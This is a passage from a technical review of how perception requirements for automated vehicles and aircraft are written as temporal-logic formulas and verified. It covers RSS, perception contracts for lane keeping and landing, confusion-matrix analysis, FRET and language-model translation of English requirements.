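Any car that starts from rest satisfies this formula at time zero. In 1,996 runs the car did not reach 80 in the first 10 s, so these runs violate the English sentence but satisfy the formula. An implication directly inside "eventually" is almost always wrong. Dokhanchi and colleagues describe a survey participant with a background in formal logic who made the same mistake and wrote a formula that no run could violate.

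Some driving scenarios are also rare. A cut-out while the subject car changes lanes occurred in 218 of the 32,398 pairs, so a test set of 1,000 similar pairs would contain about seven. Good driving can make these scenarios even rarer. If the subject car notices a turn signal and drops back in time, the two cars never become too close, so the run doesn't count even though perception worked well.

### Requirements that no detector can meet

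When the "if" part of a requirement is too broad, the network fails the requirement for reasons unrelated to the network's quality. The relaxed definition of a cut-in adds 5,273 cases in which the other car enters alongside or behind the subject car. A forward-facing camera cannot see most of these cars, so no network using only that camera could report them.

Hidden objects cause a similar problem. RSS defines an object's exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight to it. Starting the time bound then makes the requirement achievable. Until then, the car has to drive cautiously, as in the example of the parked van at the crossing.

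*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) proposes a general test for which objects perception must report. An object is relevant if it can change the set of safe paths open to the car, assuming the worst case for anything uncertain. This is more useful than a fixed radius, which would include a parked car behind a barrier and might leave out a fast car approaching from farther away. The worst-case assumptions tend to include too many objects rather than too few, which is safer, but some of the failures a tester finds will probably not have endangered anyone.

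### Judging the situation with the perception under test

If the network misses the car that is cutting in, a live monitor that relies on the network's object list has no record of that car, so the "if" part of the formula stays false and the formula holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this error a safety-critical miss, meaning that the sensing system classifies a dangerous situation as safe. The highD tests avoided the problem because the positions came from a drone, so they don't show how many of the dangerous situations a car's own sensors would recognise.

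Reported objects may also move in impossible ways. In *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications*, Sato, An and colleagues (2024) generate example runs to check what scenario formulas mean. Without limits on motion, one car in these runs "warps" past another. The researchers consider such limits unnecessary for monitoring because real cars obey the laws of physics. However, a network's output may not obey them. In the KITTI frames, for example, an identity number jumped from one pedestrian to another. A live monitor should therefore keep the limits on motion.

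For recorded drives, the solution is to judge the situation using the ground truth. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a method that calculates the safe control actions twice, once from the network's output and once from a reference. An error matters if the network's output permits an action that is actually unsafe, so the method doesn't need a fixed limit on the size of errors. If the safe distance is 40.4 m, reporting a car at 43 m when it is 39 m away is such an error, because the subject car should already be braking. Reporting it at 64 m instead of 60 m is harmless, although the error is also 4 m.

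A moving car has no ground truth to check its perception against, but it can use other sensors. In one design from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, three separate subsystems vote on whether the situation is dangerous. If each misses a danger with probability p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp², where c allows for shared causes of error. For p = 1 in 10,000, this bound is 3 in 100 million if c = 1, but 3 in a million if c = 100. The vote also rejects a danger that only one subsystem has detected. A monitor could instead evaluate the requirement whenever any subsystem reports a danger, but this would cause more false alarms.

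Cheng notes that a specification can refer to events that the finished system cannot observe. Those events are known in a simulator, so developers can also use the specification there to generate training examples for a monitor that later relies only on the signals available to the finished system.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that take only images as input. A neural network estimates the quantities in the formula, such as distances. The team compares the network's estimates with the true values on calibration drives to derive a safety margin. Subtracting this margin gives a lower bound on the robustness value that holds with a chosen probability. The formulas refer only to the past, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for future frames.

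One design estimates the current values and combines them over time, while a second directly estimates the robustness value of conditions such as "always safe over the last K steps". On a simulated pedestrian crossing, the first gave tighter bounds over short periods, and the second gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones. Both achieved the guaranteed reliability on real driving data from Waymo.

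The margin makes a requirement less likely to count as satisfied merely because its "if" part seems false. Suppose a requirement applies to pedestrians within 30 m, the monitor estimates a distance of 33 m, and the margin is 5 m. The pedestrian could be as close as 28 m, so the monitor cannot rule out that the requirement applies.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer, 2026) argues that such intermediate estimates are often brittle and poorly matched to the intended meaning. Its logic works directly with embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image, and performed well on robot manipulation tasks. But distances between embeddings are not in metres, so an engineer cannot insert the 40.4 m from RSS into such a formula.

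The guarantee from Hoxha and colleagues applies only to drives that resemble the calibration drives, and it holds only at the chosen rate. At 95%, the bound may be wrong on 5% of drives. If the monitor's own network completely misses a pedestrian on 2% of drives, all of those drives can fall within that 5%.

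## Lane keeping and aircraft landing: contracts that prove the whole system safe

In the crossing study, Gauerhof's team judged 50 cm to be a sufficient limit on position error. Researchers at the University of Illinois instead calculate such limits from a proof that the vehicle stays safe. They work out how wrong the network's output can be in each situation before the proof fails, and call the result a perception contract.

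### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a map M. For each true state x of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, M(x) is the set of outputs that perception may report there. The map has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's actual output lies in M(x). The environment includes the light, the weather and the type of road.
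- Correctness: the vehicle stays in its safe set even if perception reports the least favourable value in M(x) at every step.

If both conditions hold, the real vehicle is safe, because the proof covers every output the network can produce. This is a contract in the earlier sense, since perception guarantees that its output is in M(x) and the controller assumes that it is.

Large sets make conformance easy but correctness hard to achieve. The network affects only conformance, which engineers have to test. Correctness depends on the controller's code and the vehicle's motion, so a program can prove it.

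### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a car drives along a straight lane, y metres to the right of the centre. A network reports this offset as d, and at each step the steering moves the car back by half the reported value, so the new offset is y − d/2. The car has to stay within 1.2 m of the centre. If it is within that limit now, it will still be there after the next step provided that

2y − 2.4 ≤ d ≤ 2y + 2.4

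These limits are the contract. The table compares this contract with a stricter one, under which the car may never move farther from the centre than it already is.

| True offset | Permitted reports if the car must stay within 1.2 m | Permitted reports if the offset must never grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2.4 to 2.4 m | Exactly 0 m |
| 0.6 m | −1.2 to 3.6 m | 0 to 2.4 m |
| 1.2 m | 0 to 4.8 m | 0 to 4.8 m |

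At an offset of 1.2 m, the network may overestimate by 3.6 m but underestimate by only 1.2 m. An engineer who wants one bound for every state and both directions has to take the smallest margin, 1.2 m:

G ( |y| ≤ 1.2 → |d − y| ≤ 1.2 )

This magnitude bound depends on how the car moves. If a gust can push the car sideways by 0.2 m per step, the bound falls to 0.8 m. If the steering overcorrects and moves the car by one and a half times the reported offset, the bound is 0.4 m even without wind.

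### LaneNet and the centre of the lane

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) builds a contract for a simulated electric car. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings. Other software uses them to calculate the car's offset and heading, which it passes to a standard steering controller. The car is unsafe if it is more than 2.0 m from the centre of the lane.

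The contract covers offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15° to either side. The team divided this range into cells, for example 0.3 m by 3°, and carried out four steps for each cell:

1. They collected at least 300 simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and recorded LaneNet's output for each.
2. They used linear regression to predict the typical output from the true values. This accounts for systematic bias, such as always reporting the car too far to the left.
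3. An optimiser searched for the smallest deviation from the typical output that could make the car violate the proof's condition. Every output with a smaller deviation belongs to the contract.
4. CBMC, a program that checks C code, confirmed that the controller and a model of the car's motion satisfy the condition for every output in the contract.

The contract is therefore correct by construction, but LaneNet does not always conform to it. With the finest division, more than 90% of test outputs conformed in several cells, while very few did in a diagonal band through the middle of the range.

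The band comes from the proof's requirement that a combined error in heading and offset never grow. If the car is off-centre but already steering back at the correct angle, the two parts cancel and the combined error is zero. Only perfect perception can then keep it from growing, as in the "exactly 0" entry of the table.

Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure at the centre less of a problem because the car is already where it should be. But a well-controlled car spends most of its time near the centre, so for much of a normal drive LaneNet doesn't meet the contract and the proof doesn't apply. The table's other entry for the centre, −2.4 to 2.4 m, suggests proving only a limit on how far the car can drift, which would allow for ordinary errors there.

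The choice of condition also determines where perception has to be perfect. When the team measured the error by offset alone, this region was a band along the centre of the lane. When they used the length of the vector formed by offset and heading, it shrank to a spot where both are zero. All three conditions can prove the same safety requirement, so an engineer should choose the one that requires precision where the network can achieve it.

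### Landing an aircraft in suitable light

Li and colleagues worked in the reverse order, first fitting a contract to the network's outputs and then checking whether the contract was enough to keep the vehicle safe. They excluded difficult environments until it was.

Their main example is a simulated aircraft approaching a runway at 10 m/s along a 3° slope. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation derives the aircraft's position and orientation from them. To land safely, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The team varied the angle of the sun and the brightness of the ambient light, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 (1.0 is normal).

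To fit the contract, the team used regression to find the typical output for each state, and then a radius around it large enough to contain the chosen share of the samples. They wanted at least 90% of outputs to conform. The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to exceed the true one:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

ε is the permitted gap between the two shares, and δ is the risk of exceeding it. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500, and the team used 40,000 samples.

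A second program calculated every position the aircraft could reach if perception reported any values the contract allowed. Whenever some of these positions lay outside the boxes, the algorithm divided the set of starting positions, removed lighting conditions with large errors, and fitted a new contract. After 12 rounds, all reachable positions lay inside the boxes, and 92.4% of the sampled outputs conformed to the contract.

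The algorithm removed much of the range where brightness was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region of nearly normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the key points, but it kept a region between 0.4 and 0.6 where the sun made up for the weak ambient light. A simple assumption such as "brightness is at least 0.6" would therefore include some dangerous conditions and exclude some safe ones.

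The team repeated the procedure for a drone flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light, with a target of only 70% conformance because perception was more sensitive to these conditions. Simulations supported both sets of permitted environments:

| Environment | Safe landings | Safe drone flights |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the algorithm | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Excluded by the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

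The algorithm can also find cases in which the system fails. When the aircraft could start at heights from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm classified a group of starting positions and lighting conditions as unsafe. All 30 simulated landings from this group violated the requirement.

### Correcting the output while driving

A moving car cannot look up M(x) because its true state x is unknown. It can instead use the contract in reverse, to find which true states could have produced the network's output. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) used such inverse contracts to control a vehicle safely. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use them to correct the output of existing networks.

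Their method steers or brakes as if the car were in the riskiest of its possible states. Suppose the network in the one-dimensional example is never wrong by more than 0.3 m. If it reports an offset of 0.8 m, the true offset is between 0.5 and 1.1 m, so the controller acts as if it were 1.1 m.

The team tested this in the CARLA driving simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. LaneNet detected the lane and the network YOLOv8n detected the vehicle ahead. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car completed all of them safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with the two networks. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead.

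The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios safe (73%), and the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish them than with perfect perception. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance. They had trained another neural network on about 5,000 samples to estimate the possible states, and its estimates left out the true state in 8.8% of test cases.

The results also depend on the controller:

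| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (steers towards a point ahead) | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley (uses heading and offset) | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic control | 15 of 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception networks and estimates of the possible states, on the same tracks in the same weather, so non-conformance is probably only part of the reason for the 12 failures.

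The safety proof for the correction also assumes that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one, which can fail in lane keeping. The assumption is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking early enough for the nearest possible position is also early enough for the others. In lane keeping, however, the car can drift too far to either side. Suppose that in thick fog the network reports an offset of 0.05 m, but the car could be anywhere from 0.9 m left to 1.0 m right of the centre. The riskiest state is 1.0 m right, so the controller moves the car 0.5 m to the left. If the car was 0.9 m left of the centre, it ends up 1.4 m left, outside the 1.2 m limit, whereas it would have stayed inside without the correction.

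### From a confusion matrix to the probability of stopping

Perception contracts suit measured quantities such as position. For classes such as "pedestrian" or "other object", engineers usually summarise a detector's errors in a confusion matrix, which records how often the detector assigns each class to objects of each true class. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on work by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, uses this matrix to calculate the probability that the whole car meets a temporal-logic requirement.

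In the example, a car approaches a crossing in steps of one metre. If a pedestrian is waiting, the car has to stop in the last cell before the crossing:

G ( car in the last cell → speed = 0 )

The car must not stop earlier, and it must not stop at all if nobody is waiting. At each step, the car acts on the class that the detector reports. If the detector recognises 90% of pedestrians, then when a pedestrian is present, the car takes the action for a pedestrian with probability 0.9 and another action otherwise. Repeating this for every position and speed gives a Markov chain, from which existing software can calculate the probability that the requirement holds.

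The detector that finds the most pedestrians is not necessarily the best, because the car must also avoid stopping without a reason. Raising the detection rate usually produces more false detections, as it did in SMIRK.

The chapter evaluates PointPillars, the lidar detector from the stopped-car case, on the nuScenes dataset. Within 10 m, the detector correctly classified 1,849 of 2,907 labelled pedestrians, or 64%. That may be too pessimistic, because a car needs to detect only one person in a group to stop for the group. When scored only on whether it detected a pedestrian anywhere within that distance, the detector was right in about 72% of the cases where pedestrians were the only objects there. But this test is too lenient, because the detector can miss somebody in front of the car and still be counted as right if it detects somebody behind it. Applying the test separately to patches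 about as wide as a car gave 65%.

The calculation assumes that the scene is static, that the detector locates objects perfectly, and that its errors at successive steps are independent. The last assumption can distort the result in either direction. Suppose the detection rate is 64% and the car makes five observations:

| What the car needs in order to stop correctly | Success if errors are independent | Success if the detector always or never sees a given pedestrian |
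|---|---|---|
| At least one detection | 99.4% | 64% |
| A detection every time | 11% | 64% |

The chapter leaves tracking to future work. It also notes that the calculated probabilities are far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ or better that people often expect of such systems.

### Working backwards with Pacti

The same calculation can run in reverse, from the required probability to the detection rate. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this with an operation called the quotient. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the existing part, the quotient is the weakest contract for the missing part that still makes the whole system meet its goal. The limits in the one-dimensional example are a quotient in this sense, because they permit every report that lets the given steering keep the car within 1.2 m.

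In the crossing example, d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units. P is the probability that the car behaves correctly when a pedestrian is waiting, and r is the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises.

- The system's contract requires P ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d).
- The controller's contract assumes r ≥ 0.6 and guarantees P ≥ 1.58r − 0.622.

The system meets its goal if the controller's guarantee is at least as high as the required probability:

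1.58r − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d)

Solving for r gives r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and r must also be at least 0.6.

| Distance | Required probability of correct behaviour | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

If one unit is a metre, PointPillars, with its 64%, would fail this contract at distances below about 6 m. A developer can learn this from the confusion matrix without simulating the car.

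The numbers only illustrate the method. A car that behaves correctly in 89% of cases fails in about one case in nine, and at a distance of 10 the goal sets no requirement. The controller's contract is also an estimate, because the team calculated P for a sample of detection rates and drew a straight line below the results. Even for a perfect detector, this line guarantees only a probability of 95.8%. If the system's goal were 99%, Pacti would calculate a required detection rate of 102%, although the controller is designed to work correctly with perfect perception.

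Pacti restricts its results to linear inequalities over the missing part's inputs and outputs to keep them readable. The requirement it returns may therefore be stricter than the true quotient. Pacti's main advantage over the landing method is that it needs no network outputs, so a car maker can calculate the requirement and give it to a supplier before the network exists.

### Fourteen violations in an average safe landing

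The main objection to perception contracts is that the safety proof assumes conformance in every state and environment, but engineers can only test conformance on samples. In the 30 safe landings, Li and colleagues recorded about 30,000 outputs, of which 29,590 conformed. The other 410 or so, an average of 14 per landing, violated the contract. The proof doesn't cover a landing with even one such output, so it probably doesn't explain why most of these landings were safe.

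The landings were probably safe because a contract allows for the worst case at every step, which rarely happens. In the one-dimensional example, a car at the edge of its 1.2 m range would cross the 2.0 m lane limit in one step only with an underestimate of more than 2.8 m, while the contract permits at most 1.2 m. Smaller violations can still add up if they persist. Thirty successful landings are also weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only failure rates above about 10% (at 95% confidence).

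A proof that covers a whole drive needs a much higher level of conformance. At 10 frames a second, a car produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If at most one output in 3.6 million violates the contract, the chance that all 36,000 conform is at least 99%. To show a violation rate this low with 99.9% confidence, testers need about 25 million independent samples without a violation.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that engineers choose the contract before they draw the samples that test it. Li and colleagues used the same samples for both purposes, so their 92.4% may be slightly too high. Testing the contract on a fresh set of samples would avoid this problem.

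More samples do not help if they come from the wrong conditions. Suppose a network conforms in 99.9% of daylight frames and 80% of frames at dusk. If 1% of the test frames show dusk, the measured conformance rate is 99.7%, but on a road where 20% of driving is at dusk, the actual rate is 95.9%. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their conformance scores as probabilities of safety because they sampled all states and environments equally often. Li and colleagues limit their guarantee to conditions with the same distribution as the samples.

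Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, accept this limitation. They argue that a guarantee without exceptions is infeasible in practice, because the environment is too uncertain, and propose statistical guarantees of the form

P( error ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

This means that the error rate is at most ε, with confidence greater than 1 − δ. They suggest adding a monitor that accepts an output only if the input resembles earlier ones that the network classified correctly. One bound would apply to the error rate on familiar inputs, and another would apply to how often future inputs are familiar. They leave combining the two bounds to future work, and the result would still depend on the distribution of inputs on the road.

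This reply is fair but limited. A contract makes testing more efficient, although it does not prove that the network is safe. Testers can check a single labelled frame against the contract without waiting for a crash. They can also sample states that normal driving rarely reaches, such as a car 1.2 m off-centre and pointing 15° away from the lane.

### Guarantees that don't mention perception

Many published safety guarantees don't state what they assume about perception. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions and labelled each by subject. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels,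 compared with 53.8% for models. Perception assumptions were also less common for safety guarantees than for performance or feasibility guarantees.

The low share doesn't by itself prove that the papers left something out, because some of the systems may not use learned perception. Some assumptions about perception are also implicit in general assumptions about the model. For example, treating the vehicle's position as known in a proof amounts to assuming perfect perception.

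The survey praises one paper for stating its sensing assumption precisely. The paper proves safety if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. The crossing study's limit of one miss in five frames has the same form, but the study doesn't prove that this limit keeps the car safe.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing the interface between perception and the rest of the system as an explicit contract. The contract would state the sensor quality, weather and delays under which the outputs are reliable, and could include error bounds that vary with the vehicle's state. If these conditions don't hold, perception should report "unknown" instead of a doubtful value. The safety proof then has to cover this report too, for example by showing that the car can slow down and stop in its lane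 without a valid position estimate.

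## Translating English requirements into formulas

Engineers wrote most of the formulas in the earlier cases by hand. A hazard analysis can produce hundreds of requirements, so developers have built tools that do part of the translation. With some tools, an engineer rewrites each sentence in restricted English, which a program converts into a formula by fixed rules. With others, a language model drafts the formula from the original sentence. The best-documented projects concern robots, aircraft and spacecraft, but their requirements contain the same vague words as those for cars, such as "timely" and "accurate".

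### Structured English in FRET

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA, accepts sentences made up of fields in a fixed order. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fields with a requirement for an aircraft that takes off by itself to recognise a runway incursion, such as another vehicle on the runway.

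| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode in which the requirement applies | In auto-takeoff mode |
| Condition | What triggers the requirement | whenever a runway incursion occurs |
| Component | The part responsible | the sensor selection shall |
| Probability | How likely the timely response must be | with probability > 0.99 |
| Timing | When the response must hold | at the next timepoint |
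| Response | What must then be true | satisfy "incursion detected" |

In FRET, only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required. If an engineer leaves out the timing, it defaults to "eventually". This is risky for safety requirements, because "the component shall detect the pedestrian" then has no deadline.

FRET has a prepared formula for each of 560 combinations of field values and inserts the engineer's own terms into it. The same sentence therefore always gives the same formula. But a small change of wording can select a different one. Let p be true while a pedestrian is in the car's path, and d while the component reports them. "Whenever p, the component shall within 0.5 seconds satisfy d" becomes

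G ( p → F[0, 0.5 s] d )

With "upon" instead of "whenever", the requirement applies only at the moment p becomes true:

( p → F[0, 0.5 s] d ) ∧ G ( (¬p ∧ X p) → X F[0, 0.5 s] d )

X means "at the next time step". The first half of the formula covers a pedestrian who is already in the path at the start. With "upon", one report is enough however long the pedestrian stays there, while "whenever" requires reports to continue during that time, at most about half a second apart. FRET treats "when" and "if", the words an engineer would most naturally type, as synonyms of "upon", so using them produces the weaker requirement.

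In FRET, the response has to be a plain true-or-false expression, which rules out the persistence pattern F[0,T] G[0,D] from the start of this reference. Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of 391 published probabilistic requirements in FRET. Most of the other 57 needed nested temporal operators, time windows that don't start at zero, or an "until" with a time limit. An engineer can still express persistence by defining a signal such as "reported in each of the last five frames" and using it as the response, but part of the requirement is then in the signal's definition, outside FRET.

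### A dressing robot's 146 requirements

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated a complete set of requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps a person put on a garment. For the robot's movements, the analysts had considered what happens if an action is missing, unwanted, early or late, or has the wrong value. The analysis led to 146 English requirements. Over ten weeks, two researchers turned these into 117 different FRET sentences, with about ten hours of clarification from an expert who had run dressing experiments.

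The most common timings were "immediately" (44 sentences) and "before" (38). Only ten used "within" with a time limit. The table shows an example of each, with slightly simplified formulas.

| English requirement | FRET timing | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop moving | Immediately | G (tracking just lost → motion stopped) |
| Complete the task only when it has been performed correctly | Before | ¬(¬correct U complete) |
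| Perform corrective action in a timely manner | Within 30 seconds | G (action newly required → F[0, 30 s] action applied) |

"Immediately" means in the same time step as the trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that meeting an "immediately" requirement doesn't show that the real robot reacts without delay. Likewise, if a tester pairs each camera image with the output for that image, a perception component can report a pedestrian "immediately" even when the output arrives half a second after the image.

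The "before" formula requires the garment to have been on correctly at some step before the robot declares the task complete. If the garment is on correctly at 20 s, slips off at 25 s, and the robot declares the task complete at 30 s, the formula holds, although the English sentence probably forbids this.

The 30 seconds came from the expert's laboratory experience. In another requirement, the team translated "timely" as five time steps. The team had to choose a number each time to use FRET, but the English sentence didn't indicate which one.

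Some requirements changed in translation. One recommended tracking the user's position, warning the user at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. The team split it into three requirements, so a design that would have been acceptable with only one of these measures now needs all of them. One of the three has the same formula as a requirement from a different hazard, that the robot pause if the user moves while close to it. The shared formula requires a pause when the robot detects a potential collision. This is weaker than the requirement from the other hazard, because a user can move while close to the robot without the software detecting a potential collision.

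In another case, the robot had to listen for speech while giving spoken instructions, and to stop talking when the user spoke. Both requirements became one sentence, which requires the robot to stop talking if it detects speech. A robot that switches off its microphone while talking would satisfy that sentence. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between listening and responding is lost. If a car's requirements to "look for pedestrians" and "brake for detected pedestrians" were merged in the same way, failing to detect a pedestrian would no longer violate any requirement. The team linked every formula to its original requirements, so a reviewer can at least find such cases.

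FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a group of requirements together. It found that under one requirement the robot had to confirm an ambiguous command immediately, while under two others it had to use several input channels first. Many of the other problems concerned the first time step, because nobody had specified the robot's initial state. This check finds contradictions between requirements, but it doesn't show that the requirements are correct.

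### What a probability adds for a learned component

A single missed detection violates an ordinary "always" formula, and a neural network will miss something. In the aircraft study by Mavridou and colleagues, 19 of the 21 requirements therefore include a probability. The requirements come from the aerospace company RTX and concern a perception system for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. The system combines conventional sensors with learned components, each with a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

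Without the take-off mode, the requirement on runway incursions becomes

G ( incursion → P>0.99 [ X detected ] )

The operator P denotes the probability that the system's behavior from the present moment onward will satisfy the part in brackets. The formula holds if this probability is greater than 99%.

If the probability operator P covered the whole sentence, a detector that never works could pass. Suppose an incursion occurs in one take-off out of 200. Even with that detector, "If there is an incursion, the component detects it" is true of 99.5% of take-offs, because those have no incursion. FRET puts P after the condition, so the detector scores 0%.

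A recorded run contains only one continuation, so a monitor cannot evaluate P on it. Engineers need a probabilistic model of the system, such as the Markov chain built from a confusion matrix in the previous section. RTX used such a model, and the result depends on how the model relates successive errors. Another requirement is that the probability of detection within ten time steps be above 0.9999. If errors are independent, a detector that misses 39% of the time satisfies this requirement, since the chance of ten further misses in a row is 0.00008. If the detector instead misses certain vehicles every time, it satisfies the requirement only if those vehicles account for fewer than one incursion in 10,000.

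One persistence requirement states that if a runway detector is accurate, it must remain accurate for ten time steps with a probability above 99%. If errors are independent across time steps, this permits an error rate of about 0.1% per step. "Accurate" means that the estimate equals the true value. That can work for a class such as "runway clear", but no sensor measures distance exactly, so a distance requirement would also need a bound on the size of the error.

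The dressing study contains a probability that has no effect. The robot has to detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy", which the team translated as "with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately". The formula is

G ( potential collision → P≥0.9 [ collision detected ] )

"Immediately" refers to the present time step, in which the robot either has or has not detected the collision. The probability in brackets is therefore 0 or 1, and the formula requires every collision to be detected. Replacing 0.9 with 0.5 would not change the formula's meaning. Mavridou and colleagues describe the same effect when they explain why FRET doesn't place the probability directly before the response. Using "at the next timepoint" instead of "immediately" would have avoided this problem.

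Checking the meaning of the 21 aircraft requirements with RTX took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, but one discrepancy remains in the published table. The English sentence requires a runway intrusion detector to work with a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the formula uses 0.9999. The sentence probably should have read 99.99%, as a similar requirement does. If the intended value was 99%, the formula allows only one hundredth as many misses as intended. Each number is valid in form, so the mismatch shows up only when the two are compared, as with SMIRK's 99% requirement and its 3% limit on failures.

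Mavridou and colleagues also tested FRET's translation rules on more than 7,000 small random models. They found that the first version of some formulas imposed no requirement if the aircraft stayed in a mode until the end of the run. This kind of test can check whether a formula matches the FRET sentence, but not whether the sentence matches what the engineer meant.

### Language models on real documents

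Language models can help write the English requirements before they are translated into formulas. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Nouri and colleagues (2024) that drafts safety requirements for automated driving and checks them for redundancy and contradictions. Like FRET's check, this one compares requirements with each other, so it cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from all of them.

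*Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test of translation. The test used a 38-page document with 79 requirements for satellite software that finds the sun when the satellite has lost its orientation. Experts translated 76 of the requirements by hand for comparison. Temporal logic could not express the other three.

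The language model GPT-4o, given only the text of each requirement, produced 27 correct formulas. With the best of the existing translation tools it produced 46, and with Ma and colleagues' system, AeroReq2LTL, it produced 67 (88%). The system also produced formulas for the three requirements that should not have had any. It works in four steps:

1. A program extracts each requirement and the tables that list the software's signals.
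2. A data dictionary links phrases in the text to signals. Engineers reviewed its entries.
3. The language model rewrites the requirement in a template with fields much like FRET's.
4. Fixed rules convert the template into a formula.

The number of correct formulas fell to 53 without the dictionary and to 41 without the templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. But even a stronger model needs the tables to identify which signal a phrase refers to.

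One requirement shows the difference. If the signal from BeiDou, a satellite navigation system, is unavailable for more than 12.8 s in inertial navigation mode, the computer must "initiate an immediate transition" to the star tracker. AeroReq2LTL produced

G ( (inertial mode ∧ no BeiDou signal ∧ counter > 12.8) → star tracker on )

An existing tool produced a formula of the form G ((a ∧ b) → F c), which omits the 12.8 s period and replaces "immediate" with "eventually". The better formula also involves interpretation. If the signal disappears 10 s before the computer enters inertial mode, the deadline comes either 2.8 s or 12.8 s after the mode change, depending on when the counter starts. The formula also requires the star tracker to be on immediately, while the English sentence only requires the computer to start the transition.

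An error in a dictionary entry affects every formula that uses the entry. For the phrase meaning that the satellite has been turning slowly for 44.8 s, Ma and colleagues give the condition as "counter > 44.8 s" in their text but "counter ≤ 44.8 s" in an illustration. The reversed version would translate without an error message.

Reported error rates vary widely between benchmarks. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty examples and found that it got about 48% of their benchmark sentences wrong, while a much smaller model trained on the same benchmark got only about 2% wrong. Many of GPT-5.2's errors are therefore probably violations of the benchmark's conventions rather than misunderstandings. The benchmark also has conflicting reference formulas for 114 sentences.

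In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) found similar ambiguity in other benchmarks. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" leaves it unclear whether the robot may pass through B on the way to A. They removed 60 ambiguous sentences, 31% of two datasets. Their system was correct on 96.4% of the remaining sentences in one dataset and 100% in the other.

They then tried it on sections of the Virginia driving code, which average 273 words, compared with nine for the sentences in one of the benchmarks. Four drafts of the same formula agreed in meaning for 87% of the benchmark sentences but only 25% of the sections. One section requires drivers to make way for emergency vehicles "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", which the system translated as "eventually". A driver who pulls over at any time before the recording ends satisfies this part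 of the formula. Saha and colleagues count this translation as a success, whereas Ma and colleagues treat translating "immediate" as "eventually" as an error. Neither phrase gives a time limit, so whether a translation counts as correct depends partly on how strict the benchmark's makers are.

### What each safeguard misses

A grammar check rejects any output that is not a formula in the chosen language. Gaaloul and colleagues asked eight language models to revise a rule for a simulated driving system. The original rule did not match the outcome of 27 of 198 test runs, while all eight revised rules matched every run. However, some revisions added limits that the system's operating conditions did not support, such as changing "x is above 0" to "x is between 0 and 8". Others added new variables. The rule from Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the highest score for its explanation but only 0.2 out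 of 1 for validity, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a formula is right.

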